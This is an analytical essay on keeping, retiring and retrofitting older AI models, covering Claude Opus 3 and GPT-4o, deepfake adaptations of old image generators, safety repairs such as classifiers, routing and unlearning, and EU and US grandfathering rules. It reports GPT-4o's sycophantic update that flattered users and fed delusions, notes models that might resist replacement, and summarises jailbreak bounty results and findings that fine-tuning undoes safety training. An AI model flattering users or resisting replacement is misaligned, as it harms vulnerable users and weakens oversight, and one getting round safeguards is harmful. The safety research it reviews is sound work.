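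Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the full retirement process. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026. Requests to a retired Anthropic model normally fail, but Anthropic kept Opus 3 available to all paying users of claude.ai and, on request, through the API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also describes giving the model a newsletter for its essays because the model had expressed a wish to share its "musings and reflections". Anthropic reviews the essays before posting them but doesn't edit them.

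Most of these reasons support keeping a model's weights more than keeping the model in public use. Researchers can study an old model that the public can't access, and stored weights harm no one unless somebody steals or runs them. A promise to preserve weights may make a model less likely to resist replacement, but a model that does tend to resist is more dangerous the longer it stays in service with access to tools.

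Only the first reason, users' attachment, clearly requires continued access, and how much it matters depends on the model. With GPT-4o, the users who most wanted to keep the model may also have been the ones it put at most risk. A developer could give such users more notice and support without keeping the model available indefinitely. Anthropic considered Opus 3 its best-aligned model at the time of release, and had no comparable reason to hurry to withdraw it.

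Cost also gives developers a reason to retire old models. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Each retirement frees some computing power and staff time, which the company can put into newer models. Retiring hosted models therefore reduces the risk from old systems and can also support a strategy of making new ones safe first.

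### Who still uses old open-weight models?

When an open-weight model gets a successor, the old one stays on every machine that has a copy. The richest public data on such models comes from Hugging Face. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) examined the site's download history from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted at most one download per user per day so that programs repeatedly fetching the same files wouldn't distort the totals.

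Even after this correction, models from before 2023 had a disproportionate number of downloads. Longpre and colleagues attribute these downloads to outdated software that fetches models automatically without really using them. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloaded a small model called OPT-125M in its automated tests.

To exclude such traffic, the researchers' main measure includes only downloads of models that were less than a year old at the time. They argue that a better or more efficient version usually appears well within a year. This is a sensible way to study which new models people adopt, but it also excludes everyone who deliberately uses an older one. The raw counts probably overstate the use of old models and the filtered counts largely omit it, so the true share could be almost anywhere in between.

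Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, ranks second among models listed as created between August 2024 and August 2025, with 2.4% of their downloads. Another copy, labelled as an archive, has 1.1%. Together they exceed the 2.8% of the top-ranked model, DeepSeek-R1. People probably uploaded the old weights to the site again, which gave them a new creation date. If re-uploads are common, even a record of when each file appeared can't establish how old a model is.

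Other evidence on turnover may not apply here. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter, the marketplace where a typical leading model lost half its share within 12 weeks, but decided against it because its selection of models and its user base are limited. People who run a model on their own computers also have less reason to switch than OpenRouter's customers, since nobody charges them for each request or shuts the model down.

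Downloads are also a poor measure of danger. A company may download a model once and then use it for millions of requests, and no log records when it stops. Most downloads are of small models. The median size was 406 million parameters in 2025, although a few very large models raised the mean to about 20 billion. Many of the small ones classify text or prepare it for search, and could contribute little to a cyberattack. To estimate the risk from old open-weight models, we would need to know what people do with the few that are capable of serious harm.

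### Deepfakes made with old image models

Image generators offer a partial answer, because users often advertise what the models are for. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models that people had adapted to produce images of identifiable individuals. On Civitai, they found 34,439 such variants with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of about 2,000 variants they examined more closely across both sites, 96% targeted women. Many seemed intended for sexual images, though both sites ban sexual depictions of people who haven't consented.

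The researchers compared variants of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. Stable Diffusion dates from 2022 but includes later versions, and Flux came out in August 2024. The data run to about the end of 2024.

| Measure | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Share made for deepfakes | 7% | 29% |
| Deepfake variants: total downloads on Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |
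| Deepfake variants: monthly downloads on Hugging Face | 2,280 | 75,632 |
| Sexual variants: monthly downloads on Hugging Face | 412,207 | 291,279 |

For deepfakes, users moved quickly from Stable Diffusion to the newer Flux family. In about five months, Flux variants drew nearly as many downloads on Civitai as Stable Diffusion variants had in about two years. Hugging Face's monthly figures are a fairer comparison because they cover the same period for both families, and there Flux variants had 33 times as many downloads. But Stable Diffusion still led among variants whose names advertised sexual content, which may show real or invented people. The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 also still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, compared with 1.1 million for the most popular version of Flux.

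The deepfake variants in the table account for only about a tenth of the 15 million downloads on Civitai, because the researchers compared only variants with the family's name in the title. They didn't sort the rest by family or age. Variants uploaded before August 2024 can't have used Flux, so people must have built them on older models, but many of those models were fairly new at the time. The download counts also don't show how many images people made, since anyone who downloads a variant can make as many as they like.

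### Can a fixed model become more dangerous?

An old model's weights don't change by themselves, but people can add to them. Most of the deepfake variants use small LoRA additions. Hawkins and colleagues found guides to making them that called for as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. With these additions, a model can produce convincing pictures of a private individual who wasn't in its training data. The original developer, who may have released the model years earlier, has no way to stop this.

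Such additions have become much more common. Hawkins and colleagues note that adapting image generators used to be expensive and hard to control. Longpre and colleagues found that models adapted with LoRA and similar methods rose from 0.7% of downloads up to 2022 to 8.8% in 2025. Over the same period, quantized models rose from almost nothing to 12.2%. Quantization stores each weight with less precision, which gives the model no new skills but reduces the memory it needs, so people with cheaper computers can run it.

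Further training can also supply knowledge that a developer had left out, as O'Brien and colleagues showed with their filtered models. Better tools, such as web search or code execution, could extend what an old language model can do without changing its weights. How much an unchanged model gains from such tools over several years is an open question. Counts of variants and downloads show that people adapt old models, but they don't measure how much more harm each adaptation makes possible.

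Even modest gains from better tools would matter over time. In the earlier example, where risk fell 54% in two years, a tenth of today's risk came from components that nobody would replace. If better tools made those components 30% more dangerous each year, the remaining risk after two years would be 53% of today's level instead of 46%. After ten years, the old components alone would pose more risk than all components do today. Growth that fast is unlikely to last so long, because there is a limit to what a small old model can learn, but the share of risk in permanent components isn't necessarily fixed.

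A developer that hosts its models has more control over such gains. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and from January 6, 2027, even existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs. Versions that customers have already fine-tuned will shut down when their base models do. With open weights, an addition that someone publishes can circulate for as long as people share copies.

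Old open-weight models matter more as new ones become safer, because an old model adds less harm when people could misuse a newer one instead. Suppose people use an old image generator to make 1,000 deepfakes a month, and would make 900 of them with a newer open-weight model if the old one disappeared. The old model then adds only 100 deepfakes a month. If developers found a way to make every new open-weight model resist such use, people could no longer make those 900 with a newer model, and the old one would add all 1,000.

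## How well can safety be added to a model already in use?

A developer can make an old model safer while keeping it in service. The developer can change the model's instructions, filter requests and answers, send some conversations to another model, go back to an earlier version, train the model further, or try to remove knowledge from it. Several of these measures work well when the model runs on the developer's own servers, and some take effect within hours. They do much less for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can undo a change or never install it.

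### Instructions and rollbacks

The quickest repair is to change the system prompt. This needs no training, costs almost nothing, and takes effect as soon as the developer's servers use the new text. OpenAI did this to stop GPT-5.5 from bringing up goblins and, earlier, in April 2025, as its first response to a more serious fault in GPT-4o.

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

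The problem got past OpenAI's checks before release. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems on its servers. The faulty version was in use for about five days, the last day or two with the new prompt.

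A developer can roll back an update only if it has kept an earlier version that works, and users lose whatever else the update improved. Rolling back also restores the earlier version's faults. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points out that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while before the April update made matters much worse, so returning to the previous GPT-4o reversed only the recent deterioration.

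### Filters on requests and answers

A developer can add or update a filter without touching the model behind it. Some of the most detailed public evidence concerns Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic writes rules in ordinary language that, for example, allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to generate examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. One classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples.

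In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first tested a strict prototype on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants in a bounty programme spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

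The researchers then built a more practical version of the classifiers and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased the computing needed by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase that could have been due to chance.

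In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a demonstration system protected by its classifiers. The system held for five days, but in the last two, four participants got answers to all eight questions it was meant to block, one of them with a universal jailbreak. People who keep trying can get past a filter, just as they can get past a model's refusals. The attackers' task was easier than it would normally be, because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In real use, it could have responded to the attacks.

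*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs much less computation. It begins with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. This adds very little computation because the model produces that activity anyway. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which judges each answer together with the request that led to it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computation.

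In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests, or 500 in a million. The 2025 system's extra refusals would come to 3,800 in a million. The new design may not account for the whole difference, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the 2025 system flagged only 0.073% of requests.

It is less certain that the new system is harder to beat. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The testers found no universal jailbreak. Testers in the bounty programme for an intermediate version found none either, but experts outside the programme did.

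Developers also use such safeguards when they discover a new danger. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026) reports that both companies are speeding up safeguards on the models they already sell, as well as on internal ones. A new-first strategy alone would not have added safeguards to the models already on sale.

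### Sending some conversations to another model

Routing lets people keep using an old model while a safer one handles the riskiest conversations. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI found in its tests that they follow safety guidelines more consistently.

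OpenAI was testing the system before the end of the month, and GPT-4o users reacted strongly. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who explained that the system decides whether to switch models for each message and that each switch is temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Detecting the right messages is the hard part because they are so rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Out of a million messages, it would correctly route 450 and wrongly route about 1,000, so more than two-thirds of the switches would be unnecessary.

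Such errors matter less with routing than with a filter that blocks requests. A user whose harmless message goes to the wrong model still gets an answer, though perhaps a slower or less friendly one. A developer can therefore set a router to be more sensitive than a filter.

Routing also lets a developer's work on new models protect people who still use old ones. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If a router caught 90% of such conversations and sent them to the updated GPT-5, GPT-4o's users would get about 47% fewer undesired answers in them. This estimate is rough because the conversations the router misses may also be the hardest to answer well.

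OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that a separate model writes and ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. In tests that spanned several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's score for safe responses rose by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on harm to others. Testers showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers with and without the notes. OpenAI tried the notes with several models, but it also trained ChatGPT to use them, so a model without that training might benefit less.

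### Training the model further

Further training changes how a model behaves by changing its weights, which prompts, filters and routers leave as they are. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5, released on October 3, 2025, that OpenAI trained with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The addendum compares the update with the version from August 15, seven weeks earlier.

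The table shows OpenAI's results. The compliance scores are the share of answers that met the company's guidelines in automated tests on deliberately difficult conversations. The next column estimates the change in real use, and the last compares clinicians' ratings of the updated GPT-5 with those of GPT-4o.

| Kind of conversation | Compliance before and after | Fall in undesired answers in real use | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
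|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% to 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 97% | about 80% | 42% |

The test scores make two of the three improvements look larger than they probably were. For psychosis and mania, the share of bad answers in the test fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, compared with an estimated 65% in real use. For emotional reliance, the reduction was 94% in the test and about 80% in real use. The real-use estimates are uncertain because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of their ratings.

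Still, a cut of 65–80% within a couple of months is substantial and comparable to some of the better results from building good behaviour into new models. OpenAI made this change to its default model and relied on routing for people who had chosen other models.

Further training costs more than the lighter repairs, and it can introduce new faults. The flattering version of GPT-4o came from further training on a deployed model, in one of a series of updates meant to improve its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI concluded from this that it should not treat any launch as small.

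### Does unlearning last?

Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, such as facts that could help someone make a weapon. Training a new model on filtered data is more thorough, but it means repeating the whole of pretraining. Unlearning needs only a comparatively short run of extra training. One common method minimises

−L_forget + α · L_retain

where each L measures how badly the model predicts a set of text. The minus sign pushes the model to do worse on the text it should forget, while the second term keeps its performance on other text. A larger α protects more of the model's other knowledge but makes it forget less. Other methods disrupt the model's internal activity when the unwanted subject comes up.

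Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for unlearning. If a model has truly unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should look no different from those of a model that learned and then unlearned 1949 instead. To test existing methods, they had models unlearn a set of facts unrelated to one another, retrained them on some of the facts, and asked about the rest. Knowing the date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another, so if the models could answer again, the remaining facts must still have been in the weights.

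Most of the knowledge came back, so unlearning had hidden it rather than removed it. The retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy they would have had without unlearning. This slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing also earns some marks. If a model originally scored 65% on a four-choice test, 88% of that is 57%, which means it kept about 80% of its advantage over guessing.

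Later work supports this. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 methods for making a model forget material, and retrained one model after applying each of 11 of them. Three methods had barely changed the model. Another three resisted retraining, but only because they had wrecked the model's abilities, including in other subjects. The remaining five worked at first, but retraining restored 6 to 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material.

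Retraining undid essentially all of the effect of the most selective method. Judging by the paper's figures, the original model scored about 56%. The method reduced this by 48%, or about 27 points, and retraining restored 27 points. The method had also reduced the model's accuracy in neighbouring subjects, such as virology and computer security, by 28%.

Two other papers found similar losses. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) found that unlearning damaged related knowledge while scores on a standard benchmark hardly changed, so a developer could easily overlook the damage. *PULSE* (2025) studied models that handle images as well as text. Removing something learned in fine-tuning reduced a model's general ability by at most about 10%, but removing something learned in pretraining reduced it by over 90%. Dangerous knowledge usually comes from pretraining, so tests on facts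 taught in fine-tuning can make unlearning look better than it is.

Removed knowledge can also return by accident. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025), a standard unlearning method reduced a model's score for reciting news text from 58.4 to 2.5, but fine-tuning on an unrelated reasoning task raised it back to 57.3. A company that adapts a model for an innocent purpose could therefore unknowingly restore what the developer had removed.

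Newer methods last longer. The method proposed in that paper kept the recitation score at zero. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a standard method cut accuracy on a biology test to 26%, about the level of guessing, but a little retraining brought it back to 63%. With extra protection, retraining raised accuracy only to 36%.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a method that left models able to recall only 3% of the unlearned facts after ordinary retraining. In a harder test, they recalled 5% after a short retraining run and 15% after one five times as long. These results show that unlearning doesn't have to be as fragile as it was in 2024, but the rise to 15% suggests that longer retraining may weaken it.

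### Hosted models and downloaded copies

The next table compares how well each repair works in the two settings. The times come from the cases above, and the last column shows what someone with a copy of the weights can do.

| Repair | Time on hosted models | Main cost | What the holder of a copy can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Hours | Very little | Write different instructions |
| Rollback | About a day | Loss of the update's benefits | Keep the faulty version |
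| Filter | Not reported | About 1% more computing, some wrongful refusals | Run the model without it |
| Routing | Less than a month from announcement to testing | Slower answers, annoyed users | Use the old model for everything |
| Further training | Seven weeks between versions | Training, testing, possible new faults | Keep the old version or reverse the training |
| Unlearning | Not reported | Damage to related knowledge | Keep the old version or, often, restore the knowledge |

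A developer that hosts its models can put the same classifier in front of its newest model and one it released two years ago. Sharma and colleagues found that a guarded system's resistance to jailbreaks depends mainly on the classifier, not on the model behind it. Only the probe in Anthropic's newer system has to be rebuilt for each model, because it works on that model's internal activity.

This gives retrofits an advantage in speed. In the earlier example of a new-first strategy, safer new models took two years to remove 54% of risk. Suppose a filter removes 60% of the risk wherever it applies, compared with 80% for the safer models, but immediately covers everything except the components that nobody will replace, which hold a tenth of the risk. It would remove 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of risk on the day the developer turned it on. Real filters cover less. A filter trained on questions about weapons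 doesn't help a user in a mental health crisis, and many replaceable models run on servers the developer doesn't control.

When a model's weights are open, lighter repairs that leave the weights unchanged work only if the user cooperates. Repairs to the weights are included in new downloads but don't reach existing copies, and *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) cites earlier findings that a few steps of fine-tuning can undo safety training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that unlearning is about as fragile, because both methods mostly hide knowledge that remains in the model. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that researchers have tested resistance to tampering in so many different ways that it is hard to tell which defences are promising.

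Retrofits to open-weight models have some value because most users aren't trying to misuse the models. A company that hosts an open-weight model for its own customers can filter the traffic as OpenAI or Anthropic would, and many users will install a corrected version if it works better. These retrofits can prevent accidents and casual misuse, but they do little against someone who wants the model without its safeguards.

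### Do retrofits only treat symptoms?

One objection to retrofits is that they suppress bad behaviour without removing its cause. This is true of instructions, filters and routing, which leave the model's weights unchanged. When Anthropic's testers removed the classifiers, 86% of the jailbreaks worked again. OpenAI's emergency prompt for GPT-4o likewise did not change the reward signals that had led the model to flatter users.

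The objection is weaker against further training, which changes what the model tends to do. Someone with the weights may be able to reverse that training, but the same is true of most safety training that a developer does before release. Filtering the pretraining data is harder to reverse, but it only limits what a model knows, and it can't be done for a model that already exists.

Filtering out a model's dangerous answers is often enough to prevent harm, even if the fault that produces them remains. Fixing the fault matters more when it can show up in ways the filter doesn't cover, or when the developer uses the model's outputs to train its successor. For instance, a filter on ChatGPT's traffic wouldn't necessarily remove dangerous answers from the examples that OpenAI takes from the model for later training.

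Retrofits are also much faster than replacement. OpenAI released GPT-5 more than three months after the GPT-4o rollback, and permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT about six months after that. Suppose a faulty model causes one unit of harm a day and its replacement will take 100 days. A repair that arrives after three days and prevents 60% of the harm from then on would reduce the total from 100 units to about 42 (3 + 97 × 0.4).

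The repair can also help the developer find the cause. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process and decided that personality problems could block a launch. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes a change in how the company uses feedback, giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These changes also apply to later models.

A quick repair risks making replacement seem less urgent. Routing may have made OpenAI more comfortable with leaving GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026. Whenever the router failed to recognise a user in distress, GPT-4o still answered, and the clinicians had rated its answers worse than those of the updated GPT-5 in all three kinds of conversation.

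## What happens when rules bind only new systems?

Lawmakers mostly regulate new AI systems, though they could also require companies to repair or withdraw old ones. The European Union, California and New York all impose important duties when a system comes onto the market or changes substantially. Exempting systems already on the market from a new rule, temporarily or permanently, is called grandfathering. It spares companies expensive repairs, but experience with cars and power plants suggests it can also keep old equipment in use longer.

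### The EU's exemptions

The EU's AI Act applies some of its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI used as a safety component in a medical device. The provider, the company that puts such a system on the market, must manage the system's risks, document how it works and complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements.

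These duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment signed in July, moved the first date to December 2, 2027, and the second to August 2, 2028, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

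Article 111 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers systems that were on the market before the rules applied to them. The table shows what it requires in each case.

| Existing system | On the market before | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use | December 2, 2027 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product | August 2, 2028 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
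| High-risk and intended for public authorities | The same two dates | Compliance by August 2, 2030, even without changes |
| Part of certain large EU databases and IT systems | August 2, 2027 | Compliance by December 31, 2030 |
| General-purpose AI model | August 2, 2025 | Compliance by August 2, 2027 |
| System that generates text, images, audio or video | August 2, 2026 | Marking of its output by December 2, 2026 |

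The exemption for high-risk systems covers a whole design, including copies the provider hasn't sold yet. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool on December 1, 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the high-risk rules. This is more generous than a typical exemption for old cars, because cars wear out and their owners eventually have to replace them with models that meet the current standard. Software doesn't wear out, and a provider can copy it at almost no cost, so the number of exempt copies can grow.

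The delay also enlarged the exempt group. Before the amendment, the exemption covered only systems launched before August 2, 2026, and the same date applied to AI in regulated products. It now also covers hiring tools and similar systems launched in the 16 months after that date, and AI in regulated products launched in the two years after it. This gives providers a reason to launch a new design just before the deadline rather than just after.

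General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, get extra time to comply but no permanent exemption. Some will never have to comply because they will be shut down first. OpenAI plans to shut down the last versions of GPT-4o in January 2027, more than six months before the deadline. The deadline matters more for models that stay available longer, such as Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic still offered to paying users after retiring it.

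The Act's prohibitions apply to systems of any age, according to RGPD's *Article 111*. From December 2, 2026, the 2026 amendment also bans using AI to generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company that uses an image generator from 2022 for this purpose therefore can't claim an exemption based on the model's age.

### Rules triggered by a release

California and New York regulate frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect a year later. New York's governor signed the current version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*,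 and much of its wording matches California's.

Under both laws, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that California requires these reports only for releases after the law took effect. A model that was already on sale needs no report unless its developer changes it substantially.

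Other duties do apply to models already in use, as the table shows. The second, fourth and fifth apply only to the larger developers.

| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Applies to an unchanged old model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | At release | At release | No |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | Review every year | Review every year | Yes |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
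| Summarise catastrophic risks from internal use | Usually every three months | Usually every three months | Yes, if used internally |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts | Not required | Renew at least every two years | Yes |

These duties require developers to do fairly little about an old model's safety. New York's statement identifies the company and its owners, but it doesn't describe how its models behave. The plan covers more, and in New York a large developer that breaks its plan can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the developer writes the plan, so it largely decides how much work the plan requires on older models.

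The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. It covers, for example, a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The deaths that families blame on GPT-4o would probably not count, because they happened one at a time and the lawsuits don't allege that OpenAI lost control of the model. Many older models may also fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, which may require further laws.

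Developers also have some say over what counts as a new release. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains SB 53's main duties, requires large developers to explain in their plans how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A developer could set a high threshold, or release a series of small updates that each fall below it. OpenAI's April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, for example, was one of a series of routine improvements. Even if such an update counted as substantial, the report would cover only catastrophic risks, which don't include flattery.

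These state rules may not last. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft federal bill would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

### How rules for new equipment keep old equipment running

Economists have studied similar rules in environmental law for decades. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviews rules under which cars or factories that entered service later must meet stricter standards. In the United States, such rules apply to cars, power plants, sewage treatment and buildings.

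A stricter emissions standard for new cars makes them more expensive. Some buyers then choose used cars instead, which raises the price of used cars and makes old ones more worth repairing. An owner scraps a car if

P − S < R

where P is the car's value in working order, S is its value as scrap, and R is the cost of the repair it needs. Suppose an old car is worth $1,000 in working order and $200 as scrap. Its owner will pay up to $800 for a repair. If more expensive new cars raise the old car's value to $1,100, the limit rises to $900. A car that needs an $850 repair now stays on the road instead of going to the scrapyard.

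Stavins also gives a general model for machines that cost more to maintain as they age. In a competitive market, a firm runs a machine until a year's maintenance costs as much as the machine earns in that year. In a simple case without interest, maintenance costs nothing at first and then rises by c each year. If the machine lasts T years, it earns cT a year, or cT² over its life, and maintenance takes half of that. The other half must pay for the machine's price, M, so

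M = cT²/2, and therefore T = √(2M/c)

The owner of a $200,000 machine whose annual maintenance cost rises by $4,000 each year keeps it for 10 years. If a rule for new machines adds 21% to the price, the owner keeps the machine for 11 years.

Keeping old machines longer can increase pollution when new machines would have been cleaner even without the rule. Suppose 100 machines each emit 10 units a year and their owners replace ten of them every year. New machines emit 5 units each, so without a rule annual emissions fall from 1,000 units to 500 in ten years. A rule cuts the emissions of new machines to 4 units each but leads every owner to wait a year longer before replacing an old one. Annual emissions are then higher than they would have been without the rule for five years, the same in the sixth year and lower after that. The total emitted since the rule began doesn't fall below what it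 would have been without the rule until the eleventh year.

In a 1982 paper, Howard Gruenspecht examined this possibility for US car emission standards by estimating how strongly new car sales and the scrapping of old cars respond to prices. Stavins cites the paper for the conclusion that stricter standards for new cars can raise total emissions in the short term, although emissions should eventually fall. Crandall, Gruenspecht, Keeler and Lave later warned that longer use of old cars could cancel some or all of the direct benefit "for a considerable period".

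The US Clean Air Act sets stricter standards for new power plants than for existing ones. The short-term effects of this difference can last a very long time, because plants deteriorate and become outdated slowly. An old plant can lose its exemption from the stricter standards if its owner makes a major modification, so the rule can discourage upgrades as well as replacement.

Stavins finds, across the studies he reviews, that age-based rules delay the replacement of old equipment and raise the overall cost of reducing pollution. Only some of the studies also find that the rules slowed environmental progress. The evidence is therefore stronger for the delay than for a rise in pollution. Any rise depends on how much cleaner the new equipment is and how long people put off buying it.

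### Does the same thing happen with AI?

The effect is probably tiny for the largest general-purpose models. Both state laws let a developer put its transparency report in a system card, a document that large developers already publish. Suppose the rules still add $10 million to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to build. If the revenue the model loses as rivals improve replaces maintenance in the formula above, this 1% increase would extend a one-year life by less than two days. Gains in ability matter far more, and they draw many of OpenRouter's customers to newer models within months.

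High-risk systems embedded in other products or in a company's routines are more like power plants, in that they can stay in use for years. A hospital may use the same device for a decade, and an employer may see no reason to replace a hiring tool that seems to work. The EU's exemption gives the provider of such a system a reason to avoid changing its design, because a significant change would make all the high-risk rules apply at once.

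The cost of assessment alone could make updates much rarer. Suppose a provider redesigns its product every year for €50,000, and loses steadily more business to better products the longer it waits. Requiring a €150,000 assessment for each redesign would quadruple the total cost of each one. By the same square-root rule, the provider would then do best to redesign every two years.

Some of the updates that providers put off would have made their systems safer. For example, replacing the old language model inside a hiring tool might make its decisions fairer, but a regulator could treat the replacement as a significant change. Neither Article 111 nor the European Parliament and Council's explanation of it makes an exception for changes that improve safety. The exemption can therefore discourage retrofits to the systems it leaves unregulated. Smaller repairs, such as a new filter, may not count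 as a change in design, but a cautious provider might avoid even those until the authorities confirm that they don't count.

The EU's exemption may also give some providers a reason to build on open-weight models. A tool that depends on a hosted model can't stay the same for long, because the provider will have to switch models when the developer retires the current one. A provider that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep the design unchanged indefinitely, because nobody can withdraw the model.

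Newcomers are also at a disadvantage. A company that launches a safer hiring tool in 2028 has to pay for the assessment, while its established rivals can sell their old designs without one. Stavins argues that existing firms often support strict standards for new equipment for this reason. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are less of a barrier to newcomers, because their more demanding duties apply only to developers with large revenues.

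A fixed end date weakens the incentive to leave a design alone. Providers of systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not they change anything, so waiting only postpones compliance. For most other high-risk systems, the exemption has no end date. How strongly providers will react is still unknown because the rules haven't taken effect.

### The case for exempting old systems

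Even critics of age-based rules see some merit in them. Stavins accepts that controlling pollution in a new plant is often cheaper in the short term than retrofitting an old one. It can also seem unfair to change the rules for people who invested under the old ones.

The cost of retrofitting is a better reason to exempt some older AI systems than others. A developer that hosts its own model can add a filter cheaply, so cost is a weak reason to exempt that model. The case is stronger for a medical device with built-in AI, because its maker might have to repeat clinical tests and update devices in many hospitals.

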